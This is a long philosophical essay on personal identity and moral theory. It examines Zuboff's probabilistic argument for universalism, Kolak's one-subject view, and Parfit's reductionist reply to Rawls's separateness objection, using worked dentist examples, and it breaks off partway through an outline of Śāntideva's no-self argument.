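Zuboff regards his argument from probability as decisive. In the version in *Finding Myself*, you wake up and learn that one of two games has been played. In the hard game, the organisers gave you a list of a thousand words, each "heads" or "tails", and then tossed a fair coin a thousand times. They would wake you only if every toss matched the list, which had a chance of about 1 in 10^301. In the easy game, they also tossed the coin, but would wake you whatever the results. Since you are awake, you should be almost certain that they played the easy game.

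Zuboff thinks that the ordinary view of identity is a hard game. About 200 million sperm cells were competing to reach the egg at your conception, and on the ordinary view you would never have existed if a different one had fertilized it. Each of your parents had to be conceived against the same odds, so the chance of all three conceptions is 1 in (200,000,000)³, or 1 in 8 septillion. After 37 conceptions, the odds are longer than those of the thousand coins, and you reach that number by counting back to your great-great-great-grandparents. Universalism is an easy game, because you would have existed as whoever was born, whichever cells had met.

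The Bayesian sum for three conceptions is short. Start by giving the two views equal probability.

1. If universalism is true, the probability that I exist is 1 (given that there is conscious life at all).
2. If the ordinary view is true, it is 1 ÷ (8 × 10^24), or 1.25 × 10^−25.
3. The overall probability that I exist is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.25 × 10^−25, which is a hair over 0.5.
4. Dividing each half of that sum by the total gives a probability of about 1.25 × 10^−25 for the ordinary view. Universalism gets all the rest.

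An online defence of the argument makes an easily corrected mistake at the third step. It sets the overall probability of "I exist" at 1, because we already know that I exist, and arrives at probabilities of 0.5 for universalism and 6.25 × 10^−26 for the ordinary view. These add up to about a half instead of 1, and universalism ends up no more probable than it was at the start. If the probability of my existing really were 1 on both views, my existence would be no evidence for either.

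The starting probabilities hardly matter. Even someone who began by giving universalism one chance in a trillion would end up favouring it by about eight trillion to one, so anyone rejecting the argument has to dispute its second step.

(Zuboff's 1990 version has a hotel with countless drugged sleepers, and the organisers toss a coin 75 times for each. He says that the odds against a sleeper are then about 8 septillion to 1, but 75 tosses give about 38 sextillion to 1, and he would need 83. Nothing in the argument depends on this.)

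### Does "I exist" count as evidence?

A common reply is that someone had to be born, and only people who were born can wonder about their luck. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who runs the series Closer to Truth, calls this selection effect the obvious objection, though he isn't comfortable with it. In a letter printed in Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, Zuboff answers that somebody would have been lucky, but far more probably somebody else. Similarly, only a sleeper who has woken can reason about the hotel, but that doesn't invalidate her reasoning.

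This is a good answer. It also doesn't help to say that your birth has already happened and so has a probability of 1. If you walk into a room and find a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up, the coins have already landed too, but you should still suspect that they are double-headed.

But the sleeper in the hotel, unlike an unborn person, existed before anyone tossed a coin, and she had a list that the tosses might not have matched. Nobody was waiting in the same way to find out which sperm cell would fertilize the egg.

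Zuboff's own account of luck makes this difference important. Every roulette spin produces some number, so landing on 17 is a coincidence only if somebody had bet on 17. For Zuboff, a coincidence needs two independent ways of picking out one item from many. In the hotel, these are the list and the coins. In your conception, the race picks out one cell, and Zuboff says your dependence on that cell is the second way. On the ordinary view, though, "the cell I depended on" just means the cell that produced this human being. This describes the result of the race again, so it is not an independent way of picking out the cell. If we are animals, as Olson thinks, there was no Ana before the race with a stake in which cell won.

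Zuboff would say that this describes Ana's birth as an outsider sees it. Ben could meet Ana only if she was born, so her existence shouldn't surprise him, but Ana is tied to herself whether or not she is born. This is persuasive as long as we picture her as someone who could have missed out by not being born. That picture comes naturally, and it may be the same belief in an inner owner that bundle theorists reject.

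Philosophers who study this kind of reasoning distinguish two rules. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, so that your existence favours theories with more observers. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and a hundred if tails. You know only this and that you exist. The chance of tails is still a half under the first rule, but tails is a hundred times as likely as heads under the second.

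Under the self-sampling assumption, Zuboff's argument fails at the first step, because the fact that I exist is not evidence for either view. The self-indication assumption does treat my existence as evidence, but it favours theories that predict more observers, and universalism predicts no extra people. Zuboff himself says that universalism and the ordinary view can agree completely about which organisms there are and what each of them thinks and feels, so the assumption favours neither if we count observers by organism. If we count by subject, it favours the ordinary view, which has billions of subjects where universalism has one.

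Zuboff's result depends on the proportion of candidates for existence who come to exist. On universalism that is one out of one, while on the ordinary view it is billions out of a vastly greater number of possible people. But this assumes that the ordinary view includes a set of candidates that already included me before I was conceived, and most people who hold the view needn't accept that.

The size of the numbers is misleading here, because any doubt about whether my existence counts as evidence in the way Zuboff supposes limits how confident I can be in the result. Suppose I think there is a one in ten chance that his method is right, and that the two views are equally likely if it is wrong. Then I should give universalism about 55%, whether the odds are 8 septillion to 1 or 10^301 to 1. Zuboff told People Who Read People that he is "100% certain".

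### Which fact needs explaining

We can describe the evidence in at least three ways, and universalism does better than the ordinary view under only one of these descriptions. The no-self view in the last column is Hume's or the bundle theorist's.

| What I take as evidence | Ordinary view | Universalism | No-self view |
|---|---|---|---|
| I exist, and could have missed out | 1.25 × 10^−25 | 1 | No such fact |
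| This particular organism exists | 1.25 × 10^−25 | 1.25 × 10^−25 | 1.25 × 10^−25 |
| Someone is having first-person experience | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is a problem for Zuboff because Ana knows not only that she exists but that she exists as this woman with this DNA, which is just as unlikely on universalism as on the ordinary view. He can reply that this needs no explanation, since some organism was going to exist and she would have been whichever one did, but that last claim is what he has to prove.

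The no-self view, or empty individualism, removes the improbability just as thoroughly, because if there is no owner, nobody ran the risk of never being born. Suppose we accept this, grant Zuboff's calculation in full, and start with the three views equally likely. The probability of the ordinary view, closed individualism, then falls almost to zero, and the other two end up at about a half each. So even on terms very generous to Zuboff, his argument would refute closed individualism without showing that open individualism is better than empty individualism.

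Zuboff replies that if the present experience were tied to one moment on the clock, it would be an incredible coincidence that this very moment was the one now occurring. He infers that every experience is now, just as every experience is mine. A bundle theorist can answer, as before, that a toothache doesn't exist before it occurs, so its occurring now is no coincidence.

Zuboff also thinks universalism is the only easy game in personal identity, but this seems wrong. If there were a fixed stock of souls, each born again in whatever bodies come along, you would have been born whichever sperm cell had fertilized the egg. There may be excellent reasons to reject that theory, but it makes your existence no less certain than universalism does.

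Zuboff admits that universalism has an awkward result for his own example. If it is true, I am every sleeper in the hotel who wakes, so I was going to wake in either game, and I learn nothing from waking about which game was played. The example that makes the argument persuasive therefore works only for people who don't accept its conclusion. Zuboff says the argument can stand as it is, because it starts from the ordinary view in order to refute it. That is legitimate, as in any proof by contradiction. He adds that a universalist in the hotel should still bet on the easy game, because more of the resulting experience would then be of having been right.

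He uses the same reasoning about the universe. Physicists have noticed that life would be impossible if some constants of nature, such as the electron's charge, were slightly different. One explanation is that there are countless universes with different constants, and that a few of these universes suit life. The American logician Robert Stalnaker objected to Zuboff in 1974 that if you survive a long game of Russian roulette, you can't infer that many other people have been playing. In 1981 Zuboff came to agree that other universes don't help to explain why *this* one suits life, if I could only have existed in this one. Other universes would help if I was going to wake up in any universe that had conscious beings. He takes this as further support for universalism, though it will persuade only those who already accept that someone was there to wake up.

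### Kolak's subject and Thomson's doubt about counting

Kolak argues for much the same conclusion in *I Am You*, but mainly by criticizing the ways people try to draw boundaries between persons. He separates the human organism, with its body and history, from the subject of experience. Kolak thinks the borders between persons are like the lines geographers draw between oceans, which are useful although the water is continuous. These borders let us tell Ana from Ben, but it doesn't follow that Ana and Ben are two subjects.

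He therefore thinks, unlike Parfit, that identity can survive when a person divides. On his view, one subject lives on as both Lefty and Righty, though neither has the other's experiences, and the same subject can live in people who never shared a brain.

The comparison with oceans has a problem that came up earlier with the two lakes. Water flows from the Atlantic into the Indian Ocean, but nothing similar flows between Ana and Ben, so it isn't obvious what corresponds to the water.

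Garrett Thomson (2008), in a paper also called *Counting Subjects*, grants that Kolak has raised problems for the usual theories of identity, but denies that there must be one subject if there aren't many. He suggests that subjects may not be countable, based on Kant's claim that it must always be possible for an "I think" to accompany my experiences. On Thomson's reading, that "I" is part of the form of experience, not an object that appears in experience or lies behind it. If so, it is as wrong to say that there is one subject as to say that there are eight billion. Kolak gets his answer only by treating the subject as an entity, which Thomson considers a less plausible way to read Kant.

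It is a mistake to ask how many "heres" there are in the world, and answering "just one" does not correct it. The same objection applies to Zuboff, who says there is only one subject but insists that he isn't adding a strange new thing to the world. He could reply that he is counting a kind, as we count red as one colour. But then calling Ana and Ben the same subject means only that they both have first-person experience, which nobody disputes.

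Thomson's doubt also affects the counting claim. If "subject" means the form of experience, the claim has no clear sense. The doubt doesn't apply if "subject" means a human being or some other creature that has experiences, because such creatures are easy to count.

### Self-interest without a boundary

Universalism, combined with the common belief that special concern is justified only for one's own future, implies that self-interest covers every conscious being. Zuboff accepts this result. He thinks the ideal is equal concern for all sentient beings, and that because this would be concern for oneself, "altruism would be impossible". On his view, individual rights and moral responsibility rest on a mistake, and retribution makes no sense if the person punished is also the victim. He would still make some allowance for people's separate ambitions, because the illusion of being separate strongly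 affects their happiness.

Kolak also thinks that the conflict between morality and self-interest disappears, and he calls his position "open utilitarianism". What I owe to others becomes a question of what it is rational for me to do, given that my interests include everyone's. He doesn't conclude that I must give everything away. In his example, somebody asks a wealthy person to take in a destitute family. Being the same subject as the family doesn't by itself oblige the wealthy person to agree, and the right decision depends on the interests at stake. This is consistent, since even ordinary prudence doesn't require me to spend all my money on the worst week of my life.

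Thomson thinks ethics doesn't need any of this. People care about animals without regarding them as persons, and the interests of individual creatures seem to be reason enough to care about them. He also thinks individual beings could matter even if there were only one subject.

The obvious objection is that Ana will never feel Ben's toothache, remember it or be disturbed by it. Calling the ache "hers" seems to change the label without giving her any new motive to book him a dentist's appointment. Locke would have agreed, since he tied self-concern to consciousness, and Ana's consciousness won't extend to Ben.

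Zuboff's answer is to replace the concert with an hour of dental drilling without anaesthetic, delivered to one hemisphere while the other studies. The studying half will never know about the pain, but you would surely be afraid before you pressed the button, and knowing that half would be spared would be little comfort. Nor would many people accept an hour of agony because a drug will make them forget it. So a pain can still be my concern even if it won't reach me *here*.

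But in both of these examples the pain is part of the later life of the person who dreads it, and Ben's pain is not part of Ana's life. Relation R can explain the dread without a universal subject. If Parfit was right that Relation R is what matters, universalism could be true without giving Ana any new reason to care about Ben, since her reasons never came from identity. Zuboff's and Kolak's ethics therefore both depend on the belief that it matters whether a future person will be me, a belief Parfit used division to attack.

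Zuboff could appeal to Williams's prisoner, who still fears tomorrow's torture after hearing that his memories and character will be gone by then. He is afraid because it will hurt and he will be there to feel it. The case suggests that people care about something other than psychological connections, but not that they care about immediacy alone, because the prisoner expects the pain to be in his own body.

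Suppose that Ana is convinced anyway. She may still not have to care about Ben as much as she cares about herself. If Parfit is right that she may care less about her life in her eighties because she is less connected to it, she may care much less again about Ben, even if he is her, because she has no such connections to him. Her own toothache will also still wake her, and she will sleep through his. Zuboff expects this, since he too thinks that evolution would have produced this self-concern whether or not it rested on a mistake.

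Universalism could also make people behave worse. Ana might steal Ben's wallet and argue that she and Ben are the same person, so the money was already hers. Zuboff would reply that Ben's loss is also hers, and that she has failed to weigh it. But if Ana gets more pleasure from the money than Ben would have, she can count the loss in full and still justify keeping the wallet.

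## A burden for one person, a benefit for another: Rawls and Parfit

Ana doesn't need to believe that she and Ben are one subject to argue that her pleasure makes up for the loss of his wallet. Utilitarians weigh gains against losses in this way between people they regard as distinct. They think the right act is whichever produces the greatest total of benefits minus burdens, and that it makes no difference in itself who gets the benefits. (Most of them would still condemn the theft, because stealing spreads fear.)

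The American philosopher John Rawls made the best-known objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can reasonably accept a smaller pain now to avoid a larger one later, and Rawls thought that utilitarians had extended this rule to a whole society. He suggested that they might have done so because many of them settle moral questions by imagining an impartial observer who identifies with everyone the decision affects. She experiences all their gains and losses as her own, so she prefers the largest total and overlooks the fact that different people are gaining and losing. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

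Nagel had already complained in 1970 that utilitarians treat the desires of many people as if they belonged to a "mass person". Nozick made the point with a visit to the dentist in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People put up with the drill to avoid worse suffering later, but a society is not a larger person who can suffer now for its own later good. Someone who makes Ana suffer for Ben's sake uses her and benefits him, and nobody both goes through the pain and gets the relief.

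### Compensating and outweighing

Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) separated two claims that critics of utilitarianism tend to treat as one. The first is that a benefit to Ben cannot compensate Ana for her pain. Parfit accepted this, except when Ana wants Ben to have the benefit. The second, which he called the objection to balancing, is that a mere benefit to Ben cannot morally outweigh Ana's pain, so nobody may hurt her just to produce it. ("Mere" allows for cases in which justice requires her to bear a burden, perhaps because she owes Ben something.) A utilitarian can accept the first claim and reject the second, holding that Ben's benefit does nothing for Ana but may be large enough to justify hurting her.

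Rawls ruled out balancing one person's burden against another's benefit. Most people are less strict, and would let someone bear a small burden to spare a stranger a very large one.

Suppose a dentist can spare Ben a pain of 25 by taking a graft from Ana's gum, which would cause her a pain of 10. One way to express the less strict position is to multiply a burden by k if nothing compensates the person who bears it. The dentist should then refuse to take the graft if 10k is more than 25, which means k is above 2.5. At k = 3, Ana's pain counts as 30 and he must leave her alone, although Ben's pain is worse than hers would be. At k = 1.5 it counts as 15, so he may take the graft, though he still couldn't take it to spare Ben a pain of 12. For a utilitarian k is 1, and for someone who rules out balancing altogether no finite k is high enough.

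The multiplier has to apply only to pain that someone imposes, because nothing compensates Ben for his 25 either. If the dentist multiplied both pains by 3, he would compare 30 with 75 and take the graft. Refusing at k = 3 therefore also relies on the view that causing a pain is worse than failing to prevent one. People can accept or reject that view whatever they think about personal identity.

If drilling causes Ana a pain of 10 today but spares her a pain of 25 next month, most people drop the multiplier. Her later relief compensates her, so the dentist compares 10 with 25 and drills. He may do the same if she is unconscious and he has to decide for her, so the difference doesn't depend on her consent. In this example, believing that separateness matters morally means multiplying Ana's pain by 3 when she suffers for Ben and by 1 when she suffers for herself.

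### Later selves

Parfit replied to Rawls by appealing to reductionism, the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections. If this is true, the unity of Ana's life involves less than most people think. Some of these connections also weaken over the years, and where they have become very weak, Parfit suggests speaking of a person's "later self". He warns that this phrase only describes the weak connections and does not name a new kind of thing.

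Parfit first applies the idea to punishment and promises. In an example from his later book, a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. He may no longer deserve punishment, because his link to the brawler is now so slight, much as someone with a slight part in a crime deserves less than the main culprit. In another example, a young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century is going to inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. She may feel that only the young man she married could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

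Rules about desert and promises normally prevent utilitarians from simply maximising benefits. If connections weaken, these rules apply to fewer cases, and if identity is less deep, they may also count for less in the remaining cases. Both changes help the utilitarian. For rules about fair distribution, however, the two changes have opposite effects.

Parfit shows this with a case he calls the Child's Burden. We must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child, either for his own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to someone else, such as his younger brother. The child is too young to take comfort in any later benefit. Most people think the hardship is at least not unfair if the child himself will benefit. A reductionist may be less sure, because few memories or aims connect the child to the adult. If it would be unfair to burden the child for his brother, it may also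 be unfair to burden him for a distant later self. Fairness then has more scope, because it applies within a life as well as between lives.

The other change is in weight. The facts that unite a life and distinguish it from other lives now seem less deep, so it is more plausible that they matter less. In the dentist's case, this would lower k.

Wider scope alone leads to a strange result. If the dentist applies k = 3 inside Ana's life, drilling her tooth counts as 30 against the 25 it will spare her, and he must send her home. He can avoid this by lowering the multiplier the more closely she is connected to the later self who will benefit. Let c be her connectedness to that self, from 0 to 1, and let the multiplier be 1 + (k − 1)(1 − c). If c is 0.95 for next month, the multiplier is 1.1, and the dentist compares 11 with 25 and drills. If c is 0.2 for forty years from now, the multiplier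 is 2.6, and he compares 26 with 25 and refuses. This is more plausible than refusing in both cases, but many people will still find it odd that he should let Ana suffer 25 in old age to spare her 10 now.

The table shows the two changes separately and together, for a benefit so far in the future that Ana is hardly connected to the person who will receive it. The first number is what Ana's pain of 10 counts for, and the second is the pain it prevents.

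| Rule | Ana suffers for Ben | Ana suffers for her distant future |
|---|---|---|
| Usual view: multiplier of 3 between people only | 30 against 25: refuse | 10 against 25: go ahead |
| More scope: 3 in both cases | 30 against 25: refuse | 30 against 25: refuse |
| Less weight: 1.5 between people only | 15 against 25: go ahead | 10 against 25: go ahead |
| More scope and less weight: 1.5 in both cases | 15 against 25: go ahead | 15 against 25: go ahead |
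| Utilitarian view: no multiplier | 10 against 25: go ahead | 10 against 25: go ahead |

Widening the scope takes us further from utilitarianism, as Parfit acknowledges, and reducing the weight takes us closer to it. If the weight falls to nothing (k = 1), the scope no longer matters. But if k falls only to 1.5, the wider rule still forbids accepting a pain of 10 now to prevent one of 12 in old age, a trade that utilitarians and many other people would approve of. Parfit suggests that the loss of weight may be better supported than the wider scope, and that reductionism therefore favours utilitarianism on balance.

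### Who and when

Parfit expects a loss of weight mainly because of compensation, which requires that the person who gets the benefit is the person who bore the burden. If identity matters less, it matters less whether a burden is compensated. The objection to balancing therefore gets weaker, since it rests partly on the fact that Ana's pain would be uncompensated. But the claim that one pain morally outweighs another doesn't presuppose anything about whose pains they are. Parfit concludes that the boundaries between lives may be less like those between the squares on a chessboard and more like those between countries.

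He also compares the question "Who?" with the question "When?". Most people think that the mere date of a pain has no moral importance, and a utilitarian can ask why it should matter more whose pain it is. Suikkanen describes two ways of adding up well-being, which the British philosopher John Broome distinguished. One can add up the well-being in each person's life and then sum the lives, or add up everyone's well-being at each moment and then sum the moments. The totals agree if every experience belongs to exactly one life, a condition that a pain shared by the Hogan twins would not meet. For a utilitarian, then, sorting experiences by person is just one way of doing the sum.

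Parfit imagines that we can help only one of two people. Helping the first would relieve more suffering, but the second has suffered more in the past. Someone who believes in fair shares may help the second. He then imagines the same choice between two nations, where the one we can help more had better luck in earlier centuries. Most people would not let mankind suffer more in order to even out the two nations' histories. If a person's life is like a nation's history, perhaps we should also ignore past suffering when we choose between people.

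The example helps him less than it seems to. The people who suffered in a nation's earlier centuries are dead, so helping its citizens today does nothing for them. But a person who suffered more in the past is still here to receive the help. Treating the two cases alike already assumes that it doesn't much matter whether the person who gets relief is the one who suffered.

Parfit's reply works much better against Rawls's explanation of why people become utilitarians. The philosopher David Gauthier had similarly argued that maximising for everyone treats mankind as a "super-person". Parfit answers that a utilitarian need not think this. Doctors rightly choose the operation that will cause an unconscious patient the least total suffering, and Gauthier's argument assumes that they may do so only because all the suffering falls within one life. A utilitarian can say instead that they may do so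 because suffering is bad and less of it is better, which is equally true between lives. On this account, utilitarians don't merge people into one. They may rely instead on the "partial disintegration" of each person. (The Indian Buddhist monk Śāntideva argued in a parallel way from the doctrine of no-self.)

Not all utilitarians base their view on reductionism, though. Sidgwick, a major utilitarian, called the distinction between one individual and another real and fundamental, but thought that morality requires us to promote everyone's good impartially. His example suggests that someone can ignore the boundary between persons in moral reasoning without being mistaken about how many people there are or sharing Parfit's view of what they are.

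### The gap between one life and two

Parfit writes that on the reductionist view the unity of each life, "and hence the difference between lives", is less deep. The second claim doesn't clearly follow from the first. His evidence that a life has no deep unity comes from the teletransporter, the Combined Spectrum and division, which all concern how a person is related to someone who exists later. The separateness objection is about Ana and Ben, who are alive at the same time and have never shared a memory or a brain cell. Weakening the link between Ana today and Ana at eighty doesn't strengthen the link between Ana and Ben.

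If an insurance company is nearly bankrupt, its customers have less protection than they thought, but people without insurance are no safer. Similarly, if Ana's later relief compensates her for the drill less than we thought, the pain she suffers for Ben's sake is still completely uncompensated. Parfit's argument about compensation shows that burdens within a life are more like burdens between lives. It doesn't show whether we should worry more about burdens within a life or less about burdens between lives.

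Parfit could reply that the difference between two lives is just the absence of whatever unites one life. If only some memories and plans connect Ana to her future, then only such memories and plans are missing between her and Ben, and it would be odd to give their absence overwhelming importance. This is persuasive against people who set k at 3 because they think Ana has a soul that Ben's relief can never reach. It has less force against people who do so because Ana will feel the pain and never the relief, since they could become reductionists and keep the same reason.

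Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, accepts for the sake of argument that Relation R is what matters in survival, but denies that this affects the separateness objection. He points out that if distributive rules apply between the stages of one life, we could change our view of trades within a life instead of trades between lives. He allows that a defender of Parfit can answer that the stages of a life overlap and have no clear borders, so they make poor units for a theory of justice. That is a good reason not to treat Ana's stages as separate claimants, but it doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, who don't overlap.

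### Is moral theory independent?

Rawls gave a more general reply in a 1974 address, *The Independence of Moral Theory*. He argued that philosophers can compare moral theories without first settling questions in metaphysics, and that conclusions about personal identity do not favour one leading moral theory over the others. He thought different moral theories call for different kinds of people. A theory like his own needs people who see their lives as wholes and take responsibility over long periods, and social institutions help to produce them. How connected people are over time therefore depends partly on the morality they live by.

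This position is awkward given Rawls's own earlier claim in *A Theory of Justice* that "the correct regulative principle for anything depends upon the nature of that thing", a line that Parfit quotes with approval. If that is true, the nature of persons should affect which principles are right for them.

Moral theory can't be independent of every metaphysical discovery, because a theory of justice presupposes that there is more than one person. But Rawls may still be right that it is independent of reductionism. The objection to taking Ana's gum tissue requires only the counting claim, that she and Ben are two subjects, and a moral view about what a dentist may do to one for the sake of the other. Reductionists accept the counting claim but reject the depth claim. The depth claim may have made the moral view more attractive, but few people would give it as their reason for leaving Ana alone.

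### One body and one life

If Ana's life has a unity that doesn't depend on a soul, the dentist can keep the multiplier at 1 when she suffers for her own benefit, and the argument for wider scope fails. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard finds this unity in action. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, she imagines that the two halves of someone's brain disagree about what to do, and each sends its own orders to the limbs. Unless they agree, neither half achieves anything. A person is one agent at any given time because she must act and has only one body to act with. When she deliberates, she also has to think of herself as choosing among her desires, not waiting to see which one wins.

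Most of what people choose, such as a career or a friendship, takes years, so choosing it commits them to a future. Korsgaard therefore reverses the usual order of explanation and writes that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Parfit compares persons to nations, but she compares them to states. For her, a nation is a group with a shared history, while a state is a group that has adopted ways of making decisions and can act as one. A state is no deeper than a nation, but for practical purposes people have to treat its identity as more definite, and she thinks the same is true of persons.

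Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, objects to the argument that an entire life is one unit because people have projects and friendships. These need not span a lifetime, since a rewarding project may last a few weeks and a friendship a few months. The argument therefore shows only that people must regard themselves as lasting for as long as their projects do, which is compatible with Parfit's view.

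Korsgaard's view also has a difficulty with separateness. She accepts that there are agents of different sizes, including corporations and states. If Ana may trade her pains against each other because she is one agent, a government might claim the right to do the same with its citizens' pains. A defender could answer that citizens, unlike the halves of a brain, each have a body and a life of their own. That seems right, but then Ana is protected by having a separate life from Ben, not by their failure to form a single agent. The case of the Hogan twins also suggests this. They share control of some limbs and have to agree on where to walk, yet Krista's pleasure in a chicken finger did nothing for Tatiana.

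Robert Adams and Susan Wolf appeal to what people care about. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), Adams regards his whole life as a project, and thinks he learned to do so from his parents, whose project it was first. This lets him marry, take out a thirty-year mortgage, or start a twenty-year scholarly work. Wolf, whom he quotes, points out that small children have only weak psychological connections to the adults they will become. If love followed connectedness, a parent would have no reason to make a beloved child less happy "for the sake of an adult she loves so little". Wolf also reports that Parfit convinced her of reductionism without reducing her interest in persons at all.

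Adams claims only to establish a presumption that caring about whole lives is rational, and allows that a radically different way of life might be rational too. That presumption is enough for the Child's Burden, because it gives a parent a reason to accept hardships for the child's later good, and this reason doesn't depend on a deep fact. But people also have projects that extend beyond their own lives, such as saving for their grandchildren, so caring about long projects doesn't by itself establish the boundary between Ana and Ben.

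Broome tried to show that the unity of a life adds no value. As Steuwer describes the argument, Broome compares one person's life with two causally isolated lives that match its first and second halves, and sees no reason to think that either is better. Steuwer replies that if we keep dividing the life, we end up with momentary beings who can't achieve anything, because fulfilling a desire or completing a project takes time. This reply is convincing against very short slices, but less so against Broome's original halves, each of which may be long enough for several projects, though the second would lack anything begun in the first.

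According to Adams, by 1986 Parfit was increasingly inclined to accept the extreme claim that, if reductionism is true, nothing that happens to someone at one time can compensate her for what happened at another. If so, even next month's relief doesn't compensate Ana for today's drilling, and the dentist must use the same multiplier whether he drills for her sake or for Ben's. At k = 3 he would have to stop treating teeth, which makes k = 1 look like the only sensible choice.

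Adams answers with Parfit's own comparison. Hardly anyone thinks a nation is something beyond its people and their connections, yet most of us think one nation can compensate another for a past wrong. A shallow identity therefore seems to be enough for compensation. The example at least shows that ordinary belief in compensation doesn't require a deep self, though one could suspect that compensation between nations is really a way of helping living people.

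### From the inside

The replies about action and projects defend the low multiplier within a life. To defend the high multiplier between lives, one must show that reductionism brings Ana no closer to Ben. Steuwer argues that Relation R includes connections from a first-person point of view. He contrasts remembering that he heard Parfit speak with seeming to remember, from the inside, being Parfit and giving the talk. Ana may have learned her opinions from Ben and copied his habits, but she can't remember his toothache from the inside or directly carry out his intentions. Steuwer knows of no mechanism in the actual world by which separate people could share such states. The Hogan twins, who are joined by a thalamic bridge, may be a partial exception.

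David Shoemaker (2002), in *Disintegrated persons and distributive principles*, defends a moderate reductionism on which psychological connectedness holds in different degrees both within one person and between distinct persons. If this is right, Ana is less separate from some people than from others. If the connectedness between Ana and her husband is 0.3, the formula for her own later selves gives a multiplier of 2.4, so her pain counts as 24. The dentist may then take the graft to spare her husband 25, but not to spare a stranger the same pain. Ana might well agree to this, but it is disturbing that her closeness to someone should make it easier to justify hurting her without her agreement. Steuwer could avoid this result by counting only connections from the inside.

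A more radical reductionist could say that only experiences matter and that nothing morally important connects them. This view would help the utilitarian most, because it reduces Ana to separate moments and so removes the boundary around her. But it leaves out goods that take time, such as friendship or finishing a book, and a utilitarian who wants to promote people's good has to count these. Parfit's arguments for reductionism don't require such a radical view.

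Biagi argues that separateness is a constraint on moral justification and doesn't depend on the metaphysics of identity. Experiences still occur from someone's perspective, and a justification has to be one we can offer to that person, not to a total. Biagi's main example is "agency collapse," in which a harm destroys someone's capacity to function autonomously. On this view, other people's benefits can't justify such a harm because it destroys the standpoint from which the victim could have considered the justification.

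This explains why severe torture might be impossible to outweigh, while ordinary toothaches can still be weighed to some extent. But painless killing also destroys the victim's standpoint, and a pain that leaves her faculties intact might be worse than a mild but permanent loss of them. A utilitarian will also ask why we must justify an act to each person separately. If the answer is that they are separate people, we have restated the separateness claim, though in a form that reductionism doesn't threaten.

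Parfit's later ethics included justification of this kind. In *On What Matters*, he defended versions of contractualism, the view that right acts follow principles that everyone could accept or that nobody could reasonably reject. Critics have usually assumed that such theories need separate persons, and he never discussed personal identity in the book. Suikkanen argues that the versions Parfit chose don't need them, so he didn't have to give up reductionism. But he did not later use reductionism to defend the utilitarian method of simply adding up benefits and burdens across people.

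### If there is only one subject

Zuboff's and Kolak's one-subject view threatens the separateness objection much more directly than reductionism does, because it denies the counting claim. If Ana and Ben are the same subject, whoever suffers from the graft also gets the relief. Rawls's observer would then be right to treat all the gains and losses as hers. The dentist would have no more reason to multiply Ana's pain by 3 when she suffers for Ben than when she suffers for herself, and he should take the graft. Parfit thinks utilitarians don't need any such belief, and he says it is clearly a mistake to ignore the fact that we live different lives.

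A version of the objection could survive even this. In a note, Parfit discusses Nagel's idea of someone who expects to become all the people affected by a decision. If he will live their lives one after another, he may be willing to trade a loss in one life for a larger gain in another. Nagel asks us to imagine instead that he will split and live all the lives at once. Each would then be, in a sense, his only life, unaffected by anything good or bad in the others. Nagel thought this made it plausible to deny that a gain in one life can make up for a loss in another.

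Parfit replies that the person's relation to each future life is the same whether he lives them in sequence or at once. He adds that if all that matters is whether good effects pass from one life to another, then compensation has no value beyond its effects on experience, as utilitarians believe. His point would be decisive if memories and pleasant feelings were all that could connect a burden to a benefit. But the drilling and the relief are also parts of one life that Ana has been trying to run. She can book the appointment, dread it, and be glad next month that she went. If the dentist takes her gum tissue for Ben, she has only the dread and the pain, and calling Ben's relief hers would give her no more to be glad about than she already has as a kind stranger.

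## Śāntideva's hand and foot: from no-self to concern for others

Śāntideva, an Indian Buddhist monk who probably lived in the eighth century, argued from a shallow self to concern for everyone long before Parfit did. He made the argument in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a poem for people training as bodhisattvas, who vow to free all beings from suffering. He started from the Buddhist doctrine of no-self, which resembles Hume's view of the mind. On the usual reading, he thought this doctrine makes selfishness irrational, whereas Parfit thought a view of this kind gives utilitarians some support.

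### The king's chariot

The best-known illustration of no-self comes from the *Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue. Milinda, a Greek king in north-west India, asks a monk his name. The monk replies that people call him Nāgasena, but that this is only a name with no person behind it. The king objects that then nobody is wearing the monk's robes, and killing him would not be murder. He asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, his teeth, his feelings or his consciousness, or all of them together, or something apart from them. Nāgasena says no each time.

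Then the king tells Nāgasena that he came by chariot. Nāgasena asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels, all the parts together, or something apart from them. The king says no each time, and Nāgasena teases him for lying about having a chariot. The king answers that people use the word "chariot" because the pole, axle, wheels and so on are there. Nāgasena agrees, and says that his own name works the same way.

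Nāgasena can accept the objection that the chariot is simply the parts, properly assembled, since a useful name has to mark some arrangement. He denies that a further thing owns the parts. In the same way, a person is a body, feelings, perceptions, dispositions and consciousness, with a convenient name for the whole and no further owner.

Buddhist philosophers developed this into a theory of two truths. Finnigan (2018), in *Madhyamaka Ethics*, explains the version in the Abhidharma, the earliest Buddhist scholastic literature. Conventional truths are about things that exist partly because of how people group and name them, such as chariots and persons. Ultimate truths are about the simple physical and mental events that remain when analysis can go no further, each with a nature of its own. For example, it is conventionally true that Ana has a toothache, but ultimately a pain occurs among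 other events and there is no person who has it.

Śāntideva belonged to a later school, Madhyamaka. Its founder, Nāgārjuna, argued that whatever depends on causes cannot have a nature of its own. Since everything depends on causes, nothing is ultimately real in the Abhidharma sense, and a pain is no more real than the person who has it.

### Verses 90 to 103

The argument comes in the poem's eighth chapter, on meditation. It runs roughly as follows:

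1. Everyone wants happiness and dislikes suffering, as I do, so nothing special about me justifies protecting only myself (verses 90–96).
2. Someone may say that other people's suffering doesn't hurt me. But my future suffering doesn't hurt me now either, and I guard against it (97).
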